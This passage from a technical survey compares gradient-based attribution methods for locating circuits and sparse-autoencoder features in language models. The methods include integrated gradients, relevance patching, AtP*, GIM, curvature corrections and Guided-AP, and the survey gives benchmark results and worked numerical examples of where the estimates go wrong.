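The measured effect also depends on the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline in image classification as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. A corrupted prompt, by contrast, is a meaningful sentence with a different answer. If the feature in the saturation example has a value of 1 on the corrupted prompt, its true effect falls from 0.950 to 0.318, because the metric has already covered most of its range when the feature reaches 1. Both numbers are correct. The larger is the effect of removing the feature, and the smaller is the effect of replacing its clean value with its corrupted one. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the baseline.

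### Interpolating activations or embeddings

IG is harder to apply inside a deep model because features in later layers depend on features in earlier ones. Marks and colleagues interpolate the activations directly. They can process features together if none depends on another, such as all those in one layer's MLP output, but they have to repeat the procedure for each such group, so the amount of computation grows with the model's depth.

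Hanna and colleagues avoid the repetition by interpolating only the token embeddings. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the connections ("edges") between attention heads and MLP layers. It runs the whole model on blends of the clean and corrupted embeddings, averages the gradients for every component over those runs, and multiplies each average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. With five blends, it takes about five times as long as plain edge attribution patching (EAP), whatever the model's depth. Its scores do not satisfy completeness exactly, because a straight path through the embeddings does not produce straight paths in the activations of later layers.

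Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used each method's scores to choose a circuit and measured its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every connection outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. The EAP-IG circuits matched or beat the EAP circuits on every task, with the largest differences on subject–verb agreement and on naming the category a word belongs to. On agreement, the EAP circuits had zero faithfulness until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching soon exceeded 0.8.

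The reason for the improvement is less clear than the saturation example suggests. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, higher than EAP's, but its errors were only slightly smaller on average and not smaller on every task. Its ranking of all connections was further from the exact ranking than EAP's, though it did better among the 50 or so most important connections, which matter most for a small circuit. Three blends worked about as well as 50, and averaging only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did as well as EAP-IG on every task except agreement. That average gave the largest overestimate in the table above, so an estimate can be inaccurate and still be useful for choosing components.

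### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, a method meant to avoid the extra runs. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks. This technique starts with the metric's value and passes it backward through the network, dividing each component's share among its inputs. Its rules are designed for conservation, meaning that the shares at each layer add up to the same total.

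Most of the rules treat some part of a nonlinear step as a constant. GELU, a common nonlinear function in MLP layers, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.977 and the output is 1.95. Input times gradient gives 2.17, more than the output, because the gradient also includes the change in the factor. Treating the factor as constant gives 1.95, the same as the output. The rules also treat attention weights as constants, which makes an attention head a fixed weighted sum, and they do the same with the number a normalization layer divides its input by. Where a model multiplies two values, such as 2 and 3, input times gradient assigns the full product of 6 to each, for a total of 12, while RelP assigns 3 to each.

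Applying the same idea to the saturation example means writing the metric as 3 × 0.317 and holding 0.317 constant, which gives a score of exactly 0.950. The score is exact because the baseline is zero. If the corrupted value is 1, the score is 2 × 0.317 = 0.633, about twice the true effect of 0.318. The gradient's estimate of 0.100 is closer. Conservation therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate for a pair of prompts.

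Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlation greatly for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but less for attention outputs. Correlation ignores scale, so these results do not show that the scores have the right size.

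The evidence for RelP on features is narrower. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment of Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M with the same SAEs. RelP found feature circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step IG, using only as much compute as plain attribution patching. It did better than IG when they removed the SAE reconstruction errors for the attention and MLP layers. RelP's main practical drawback is that someone has to choose suitable rules for each model architecture, which is unnecessary with gradients.

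### A benchmark for the methods

Such comparisons are hard to combine because each uses its own models, prompts and measures. The circuit-localization track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares the methods on a shared set of tasks and models. Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks with fixed counterfactual prompts: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, ARC science questions, and simple multiple-choice questions whose answers are stated in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that a box is brown and then ask for its color. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

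A method has to score every component or connection. The evaluators then use the scores to build ten circuits, which contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and replace every activation outside each circuit with its value from the counterfactual prompt. They measure the difference between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers. If this difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

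Mueller and colleagues summarize the ten values in two ways because researchers use circuits for two purposes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, and methods score well by finding components that help the model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best, and methods score well by finding components that reproduce the model's behavior, including those that hurt performance. A circuit that leaves out the harmful components might have a faithfulness of 1.5, which would improve the CPR but worsen the CMD.

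The table gives the CMD for some of the methods, with Qwen-2.5 0.5B on IOI and Llama-3.1 8B on the other tasks.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Color questions | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| IG over embeddings, connections | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
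| IG over activations, connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that IG over embeddings (EAP-IG) performs best on average. However, the ARC results matter most for tracing benchmark scores, and IG had no advantage there. On ARC Challenge, plain attribution patching did better than either form of IG. This is only one model, so we can't conclude that IG is worse on realistic questions, but we clearly can't assume that its success on IOI carries over to them.

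Scores for whole components were barely better than random on ARC. One reason is that MIB measures a circuit's size by counting every outgoing connection of each attention head or MLP layer it includes, which limits how small these circuits can be.

Exact patching did not always score best either. It had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. MIB also uses a small model trained to contain a known circuit to measure how well the scores separate connections inside the circuit from those outside. On this measure, where chance is 0.5, exact patching scored 0.28 and IG over activations scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it takes so much compute that they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that the effect of changing one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.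 Gradient methods approximate those same one-at-a-time effects, so even a perfect estimate would not guarantee a good circuit.

None of these results concern SAE features. Better attribution scores can't make up for an SAE dictionary that represents the relevant variable badly, and a separate MIB track tests how well features represent such variables. Researchers specify a variable that the model should compute, such as the position of the right option, and look for the part of an activation that carries it. They then copy in that part of the activation from another question and check whether the answer changes as predicted. On ARC Easy with Gemma-2 2B, a learned selection of ordinary activation coordinates passed 80% of these tests for the option's position at the best layer, and a learned selection of SAE features passed 70%. For the answer letter, the figures were 99% and 89%.

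### Learning the scores

The leading entry on the MIB leaderboard learns its scores by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published the method in September 2026. Every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random budget *k*, the number of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*, with higher scores giving higher weights.
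3. Run the model with each component's activation set to a blend of the value it computes in this run and its counterfactual value, in proportion to its weight.
4. Measure the logit difference and use its gradient to raise the scores of components that help more than average and lower the others.

The budget changes at every step, so the final scores have to work for circuits of every size. A larger budget only adds components to those already there, so the circuits are nested like Russian dolls. Earlier methods of this kind trained a separate selection for each size. Running two of them over a range of sizes took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution.

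The method is closely related to IG. At the start all the weights are equal, so the first update averages gradients along a path between the counterfactual and the original activations. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of simple gradient descent are a reweighted form of IG, shifted by a constant. Later steps differ from IG because the scores separate, so the model increasingly runs with its important components intact and the rest replaced, which is also how MIB tests a circuit. The learned scores can therefore reflect combinations of components that scores computed one at a time would miss.

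On MIB's private test set, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. This is a larger improvement at finding helpful components than at describing the model, because a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference was, on average, several times the full model's. Arora and colleagues trained the scores to maximize that difference, which favors leaving out components that push the model away from the right answer.

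They also point out two flaws in CPR. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so a few very high values can hide circuits that perform badly. Second, large circuits dominate the area under the curve, so even random scores earn about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from near 0 to 1 between half the model and the whole model. Their alternative, compactness, measures how often the circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one, and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution beat IG for some kinds of components and came close behind it for others. The components tested included SAE features of MLP outputs in Llama, with the reconstruction error scored separately.

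The learned scores avoid one limitation of IG. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. The theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka scores, which are neither complete nor linear. But these scores are less informative about individual questions. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the scores only rank the features, and the ranking is for a whole set of prompts, so we can't use it to conclude, for example, that a feature added 0.4 to the margin of question 17.

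### What the methods cost

| Method | Model runs | Separate score for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | One forward pass per feature and question | Yes |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per question | Yes |
| Relevance patching | Same as attribution patching | Yes |
| IG over embeddings | About five forward and backward passes per question | Yes |
| IG over activations | About ten forward and backward passes per question, for each group of independent features | Yes |
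| Matryoshka attribution | Thousands of training steps for the whole set | No |

IG over activations takes a lot of compute when it covers every layer, but Ge and colleagues traced features at only one layer. With ten steps, 1,000 prompts and 32 checkpoints, this takes about 320,000 forward and backward passes per task. Exact patching of every feature would take about 98 million forward passes for each checkpoint. Arora and colleagues used 5,000 training steps in their experiments on features. With one pair of prompts per step, that would take about as much compute as five-step IG on 1,000 questions.

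Fast approximate methods and exact methods also work well together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP identified circuits better and much faster than ACDC, an automated procedure based on exact patching. They recommend using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest. The same approach suits features, because exactly patching a shortlist of 100 is feasible even if patching 98,304 is not. However, exact patching cannot recover a feature that the estimate wrongly left off the list. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components.

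### From tokens and questions to one number

To explain a benchmark result, researchers have to combine thousands of scores, each for one feature at one token position in one prompt. For *N* questions that do not follow a template, the sum over positions and the average over questions that Marks and colleagues use are

$$s_{iq} = \sum_t \text{attr}_{iqt} \qquad\qquad \bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} s_{iq}$$

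Here *s*ᵢq is the score of feature *i* on question *q*, and the sum runs over token positions *t*. Summing over positions makes sense if the planned intervention changes the feature everywhere in the prompt, but it favors features active on many tokens. A background feature with a score of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.02 on a 20-token question and 1.0 on a 1,000-token question, so a few long questions can determine its average across questions. Averaging over positions removes this dependence on length but makes a feature that acts on one decisive word look negligible in a long question. For templates, Marks and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a separate score for each position.

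The average over questions raises a similar problem with signs. One can average the scores as they are or average their absolute values.

| Feature's score on the questions | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 on half, −0.4 on the rest | 0 | 0.4 |
| +0.1 on all | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 on all | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| +2.0 on 5%, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A feature that promotes the letter A on a two-option test could produce the first row. It raises the margin when A is correct and lowers it when B is, so it strongly affects every answer but leaves the mean margin unchanged. The signed average is the right quantity for explaining a score because it estimates how much the mean margin depends on the feature. The average of absolute values is more useful for finding out how the model chooses its answers, since it estimates how much the feature affects the margin on a typical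 question, in either direction.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. Marks and colleagues average first, then keep the features whose average is large in absolute value. This finds a feature that consistently hurts, as in the third row, but misses the one that promotes A. Taking absolute values before averaging finds both, but prevents random errors in the estimates from cancelling. For example, a feature with no real effect and errors of 0.05 in either direction has a signed average near zero but an average absolute value of 0.05.

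The features in the second and last rows tie on both averages, although one helps a little on every question and the other is decisive on one question in twenty. Averaging over checkpoints can hide the same kind of difference. Ge and colleagues rank features by their mean score across all 32 checkpoints, so a feature that scores 0.6 at eight of them and zero at the others ranks the same as one that scores 0.15 throughout. Keeping the individual scores allows researchers to separate such cases and to compare questions that the model answers correctly with those it gets wrong.

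## When the gradient estimate is wrong

A gradient-based attribution score is exact only if the metric changes linearly between a feature's clean and corrupted values, which it rarely does inside a transformer. Underestimates matter most, because exact patching of a shortlist corrects overestimates but misses features whose scores were too low to make the list.

### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to that token's key barely affects the weights, but replacing the key can change them a great deal.

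Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and one has an attention score 7 higher than the other. The higher-scoring token's weight is then 0.999. If patching its key makes the two scores equal, its weight falls to 0.5. The gradient estimate, which uses the slope at the clean value, gives a fall of only 0.006, about 80 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues found this kind of error in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country. Many queries and keys had large effects but ranked low in the gradient estimates, often where patching changed the attention weights a lot. AtP*, the improved method they published in 2024, recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

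However, AtP* makes this correction only for queries and keys. The gradient for a plural-noun feature in an earlier layer, which may work by changing a key, still passes through the saturated softmax. IG can give a better estimate if some of its points lie on the steep part of the curve.

### Paths that cancel out

When a feature raises the metric by one route and lowers it by another, a modest gradient error on one route can cause a large error in the estimated total effect. Suppose a feature adds 1.00 to the metric directly and subtracts 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the subtraction by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. If it overstates the subtraction by 20%, the estimate is -0.08, which has the wrong sign.

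AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. When it blocks the layer that subtracts 0.90, the score rises to 1.00, which increases the average. The extra backward passes add compute. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so GradDrop can be used to select features for an exact check, but it doesn't show whether they help or hurt.

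Some evidence suggests that cancellation was the cause. Two of the neurons whose ranks GradDrop corrected most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. A third such neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have happened in some other way. Kramár and colleagues also found that cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts. Benchmark averages should therefore suffer less from cancellation than the scores for single questions.

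### Softmax redistribution

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another way attention can hide an important component. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If an intervention suppresses one token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if both scores fall.

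The gradient shows the same thing. Let *z* be an output logit, *s*ⱼ the attention weight on token *j*, *a*ⱼ its attention score before the softmax, and *g*ⱼ the effect on *z* of one more unit of weight on that token. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If every token with substantial weight has the same *g*, the terms that would otherwise be large are zero, so the gradient for the attention score is almost zero even though the head as a whole may be essential. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

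Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) addresses this problem by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the attention weights. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and only the first two tokens carry the information, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.005 for each of those two. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the value rises to 0.031. GIM also treats the divisor in normalization layers as a constant and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two activations, much as RelP does.

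On the public test set of MIB, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On ARC Challenge with Llama-3.1 8B, GIM scored 1.65, against 0.98 for EAP-IG and 0.82 for EAP. On CMD, GIM was about level with EAP-IG. The softmax correction may not account for most of the improvement. Edin and colleagues tested the effect of removing each modification in turn on a related task, which was to find the input tokens that matter most. On yes/no questions with Gemma-2 2B, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the higher softmax temperature, to 0.37 without the constant divisor, and to 0.09 without the halving.

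Even with redistribution, the gradient is right about a single patch. Changing only one of the two attention scores leaves the output unchanged, so an estimated effect of zero is correct. GIM estimates the effect of changing all the interacting scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that they assumed every intervention would affect all the interacting scores. A researcher who wants to know what happens when one feature changes may therefore get a worse estimate from GIM than from the plain gradient.

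### Measuring the curvature

These remedies each target a known cause. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead measure how strongly the metric curves in the direction of the patch, whatever the reason. If patching changes an activation vector **a** by **δ**, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$m(\mathbf{a}+\boldsymbol\delta) - m(\mathbf{a}) = \underbrace{\nabla m\cdot\boldsymbol\delta}_{\text{first-order estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol\delta^{\top} H\,\boldsymbol\delta}_{\text{second-order term}} + \Phi(\boldsymbol\delta)$$

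Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, and Φ is the remainder. For a single feature, *H* is the second derivative with respect to its activation. If *H* changes smoothly along the path, Φ is at most proportional to the cube of the patch's size, so for a small enough patch the second-order term accounts for nearly all the error.

Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate gives the reliability score:

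$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\boldsymbol\delta^{\top} H\,\boldsymbol\delta\right|}{2\left|\nabla m\cdot\boldsymbol\delta\right|}$$

A value near zero means the omitted curvature is small compared with the estimate. When the value is around 1, the curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

The metric 1 − *e*⁻ᶠ from the discussion of saturation illustrates this. Removing the feature reduces its activation from 3 to 0. The table gives the resulting change in the metric, and the attribution score is the negative of that change.

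| Estimate | Change in the metric |
|---|---|
| Exact | −0.950 |
| First order | −0.149 |
| Second order, one step | −0.373 |
| Second order, three steps | −0.830 |
| Second order, five steps | −0.902 |
| IG, six midpoints | −0.940 |

At *f* = 3 the curvature has the same size as the slope, 0.0498, so the second-order term is −½ × 9 × 0.0498 = −0.224. Dividing its size by that of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score of 1.5, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. The score still understates the error, which is actually 5.4 times the size of the estimate. The change from 3 to 0 is so large that the terms beyond second order contribute more to the error than the second-order term does.

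The multi-step method reduces the remainder by dividing the change into *K* equal parts, measuring the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adding up the predicted changes. The bound on the remainder falls with the square of *K*. In the example, three steps recover most of the true effect, though IG evaluated at the midpoints comes closer with the same number of backward passes.

### Why local corrections miss the error

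Zhang and Wang found that correcting the estimates using only the local curvature at the patched component, such as that of a neuron's own activation function, doesn't work, although it would take less compute. In three model families, the curvature of the metric as a function of a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

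Most of the curvature comes from how later attention, MLP and normalization layers respond to the change. The decoder of a residual-stream feature adds a fixed direction in proportion to the feature's activation. This step is linear, so any curvature in the feature's effect on the metric must arise downstream.

The full Hessian is too large to compute, with almost 10 billion entries for a dictionary of 98,304 features. But the correction needs only the product of the Hessian and **δ**, which automatic differentiation can compute directly. The researcher takes the dot product of the metric's gradient with **δ**, then differentiates the result. The correction is half the dot product of this new gradient with **δ**. In practice, this takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

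### How well the correction works

Zhang and Wang tested the method on models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides IOI, they used factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

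| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
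| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The correction works very well on IOI in most models, but in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. The patches there are so large that the second-order estimate overshoots. Using five steps brought the error back below that of attribution patching. With equal compute, the five-step method and IG were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks in the smaller models, and the five-step method did better on the other two.

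The results for factual completion are much worse. Zhang and Wang corrupted these prompts by replacing one token with a random one, and errors of 32% to 64% remained after five steps, depending on the model. IG along the same path would give the exact effect with enough points, so ten points were presumably too few for such disruptive changes. Using a carefully matched corrupted prompt may improve accuracy more than using a better estimator.

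The correction matters most for components near the cutoff of a circuit. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by its true effect on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. The one-step correction moved the head up to 12th. Across all heads, however, the correction barely changed how closely the estimated ranking matched the true one. On ARC Easy with Gemma-2 2B, the five-step method also had better MIB scores than EAP-IG, with a CPR of 1.94 against 1.60 and a CMD of 0.017 against 0.043.

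Zhang and Wang also compared GIM with attribution patching on single heads. GIM was significantly worse on 12 of 13 tasks, as expected of a method designed for joint changes. On GPT-2's version of IOI, for example, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. But in a smaller comparison with 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. AtP* lowered it to 2.9% and the one-step correction to 1.0%.

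### Using the reliability score

In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of the components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off. The score did much better once Zhang and Wang set aside the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects, which matter least.

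One proposal is to correct only the components that the score flags, which reportedly captured 97% of the gain on IOI in GPT-2 with 28% of the computation. This reduction is hard to reconcile with the score's definition, which includes the second-order term, so calculating the score already gives the one-step correction. The score is better used to select features for a multi-step estimate or exact patching.

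Computing corrections for many components at once also has a drawback, because a joint Hessian-vector product combines each component's own curvature with its interactions with everything else that changes. However, the joint computation is much faster. IG took about 25 GPU-days per task in the largest models because it handled each head separately, whereas the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. Zhang and Wang attribute the speedup to the fact that one Hessian-vector product covers all heads.

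In the earlier example, the metric is the product of two features, both equal to 1, and the first-order estimate of the effect of removing either one alone is exactly right. Correcting both estimates jointly would change each from −1 to −0.5, the same split that IG makes. A researcher who wants the effect of removing each feature alone therefore cannot jointly correct the estimates for all the thousands of features in a dictionary.

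### What changes for sparse features

Most of these results concern heads and neurons. Zhang and Wang note that an SAE encoder adds its own curvature through functions such as ReLU, but they leave the size of this effect to future work. The curvature can also go undetected, because a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it bends only at zero. If an upstream change would switch on an inactive feature, both the gradient and the second derivative through its encoder are zero, and a reliability score can't detect what the estimate misses.

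The encoder doesn't matter when researchers patch a feature at one layer and measure the effect on the output, because the feature's activation comes after its encoder. Zhang and Wang tested this simpler case in an appendix, with about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2 on IOI. First-order estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects, and the one-step correction reduced the remaining error by 81% to 86%. A single feature usually changes the residual stream only a little, which makes a linear estimate more accurate. When they patched the whole residual stream vector in GPT-2, the median error was 42%.

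This is reassuring for studies that trace features at a single layer, such as Ge and colleagues'. But the evidence comes from one small model and one template task, and a near-perfect correlation over thousands of features does not rule out a serious error on a few of them. The encoder becomes a problem when researchers trace effects from one feature to another.

### Scores that change with the prompts

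An estimate can be accurate for every prompt and still give an unstable average. In the example from the previous section, one feature added 0.1 to the margin on every question, and another added 2.0 on 5% of questions and nothing on the rest, so both have a true average of 0.1. But a random sample of 20 questions has a 36% chance of including none of the questions on which the second feature matters, which would make its estimated score zero. With 100 questions, the standard error of its average is still 0.04. Resampling the questions and recomputing the scores shows how much a ranking depends on which questions were sampled, even when the estimate for every prompt is exact.

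*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) treats circuit discovery as a statistical estimation problem and analyzes the variance of EAP-IG. The paper finds that EAP-IG's results are unstable when researchers vary the prompts or the method's settings. A single EAP-IG ranking should therefore come with a measure of its spread, just as a benchmark score should.

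*Beyond Patching* measures the effect of wording more directly. Zhang and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and compared the gradients in GPT-2 small. For simple agreement sentences, the gradients for paraphrases of the same prompt differed 13% as much as the averaged gradients of different prompts did. The figure was 57% for IOI and 81% for questions about the colors of objects, where rewording a question changed the gradient almost as much as asking a different one.

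The spectral method for ranking components takes these gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations, and stacks the averages for 100 prompts into a matrix. It then uses singular value decomposition in each layer, separately for attention and MLP weights, to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation. A head scores highly if it contributes a lot to these directions and the gradients in its layer point the same way across prompts.

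On IOI in GPT-2 small, all ten top-ranked heads belonged to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers identified by hand. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so the shared directions seem to carry the useful information. But the method doesn't estimate the effect of any particular patch, so it can't correct an attribution score. Zhang and colleagues also say that its sensitivity to the choice of paraphrases needs further study.

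### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that, on a single prompt, attribution patching tends to err in the same direction for many components in a layer. Its method, Guided-AP, relies on this pattern, which means a few exact measurements can correct the unchecked estimates.

Guided-AP first patches a small sample of components, including some with low scores, and calculates the error of each estimate. It then adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked, and uses the rest of its budget to patch the highest-ranked components exactly. The median works better than the mean here because a few errors are huge. If five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.40, the median of −0.02 is a sensible correction for most components, but the mean of 0.064 has the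 wrong sign.

With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with exactly patching only the top-ranked neurons for the same amount of time. In Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14% to 18%, although the method measured only 1% of the neurons in each layer. The sample used for the correction has to be representative. Taking the correction from the top-ranked neurons instead nearly doubled the error on two of three tasks.

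A second version learns each component's typical error from some prompts and applies it to others. This suits benchmarks, where the target is an average over many questions. On factual completion, it cut the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75% to 79% in two models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. The heads measured on each prompt were chosen by the size of their estimates, so the measured errors were probably not typical. Where the correction helped, it took 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning it had used.

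Neither version helped much in identifying the most important components. On single prompts, Guided-AP and simply checking the top scores both found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP is therefore more useful for estimating how much components contribute than for finding the most important ones. The researchers leave sparse features to future work, and the shared correction would need to change for them. A feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect and no error, so adding the median error to its score would make the score less accurate.

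### Which estimates deserve an exact check

Exact patching starts with the top-ranked features and removes those whose scores are too high. Finding features whose scores are too low requires checking lower-ranked features too.

Features just below the cutoff are worth checking, since even a moderate error can wrongly exclude them. So are features whose activation changes a lot between the two prompts but whose gradient is close to zero, because both saturation and cancellation can produce this pattern. A high reliability score is also a reason to check a feature, as is a score that changes sign between paraphrases or between methods. Arora and colleagues found that their learned rankings and those of gradient methods disagreed mainly about MLP layers, so features in those layers are good candidates for checking.

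These signs can miss errors, so Kramár and colleagues also test the components left off the shortlist. They repeatedly patch random subsets of these components and compare the average result with and without a given component in the subset. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect, and a statistical test puts an upper limit on the largest effect still missing from the shortlist. In one of their tests, they could tell from this limit fairly early that a large effect lay outside the top 1,024 components. The shortlist is too short if the limit is higher than the smallest effect on it.

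## Tracing effects from feature to feature across layers

An attribution score estimates how much a feature affects the task metric, but not whether it does so directly or through other features. The plural-noun feature at "teachers" might raise the logit of "are" directly, or it might activate a feature at "desk" that promotes plural verbs. To distinguish these cases, researchers also score the connections between features. They have built circuits this way from SAE features, transcoder features and ordinary neurons.

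### Circuits of SAE features

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. They treated each feature and each reconstruction error at each token position as a node, and kept the nodes whose attribution scores exceeded a threshold in absolute value. They computed these scores with integrated gradients because plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

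The chain rule gives a score for the edge between two nodes. If *u* is an earlier feature, *d* a later one and Δ*u* the difference in *u*'s activation between the clean and corrupted prompts, the effect that passes along the edge is approximately

$$\Delta u\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}$$

Suppose Δ*u* is 3 for the plural-noun feature, each unit of it adds 0.2 to a plural-verb feature, and each unit of that feature adds 0.5 to the margin. The edge between the two features has a weight of 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the plural-noun feature has a total score of 0.54, the remaining 0.24 reaches the margin by other routes. Blocking the gradient at intermediate nodes keeps their effects out of the edge weight. A second threshold then removes the weak edges.

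The thresholds determine how much of the model's behavior the circuit covers. For sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set a fairly high node threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. This circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance. It shows a plausible mechanism for agreement, but most of the performance depends on nodes it leaves out.

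An error node can score as highly as any feature, but it is a whole vector that nobody can describe. Marks and colleagues removed these nodes to test how much their circuits rely on them. Removing the residual-stream errors badly disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. Removing only the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, so every later layer loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct there.

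### Attribution graphs

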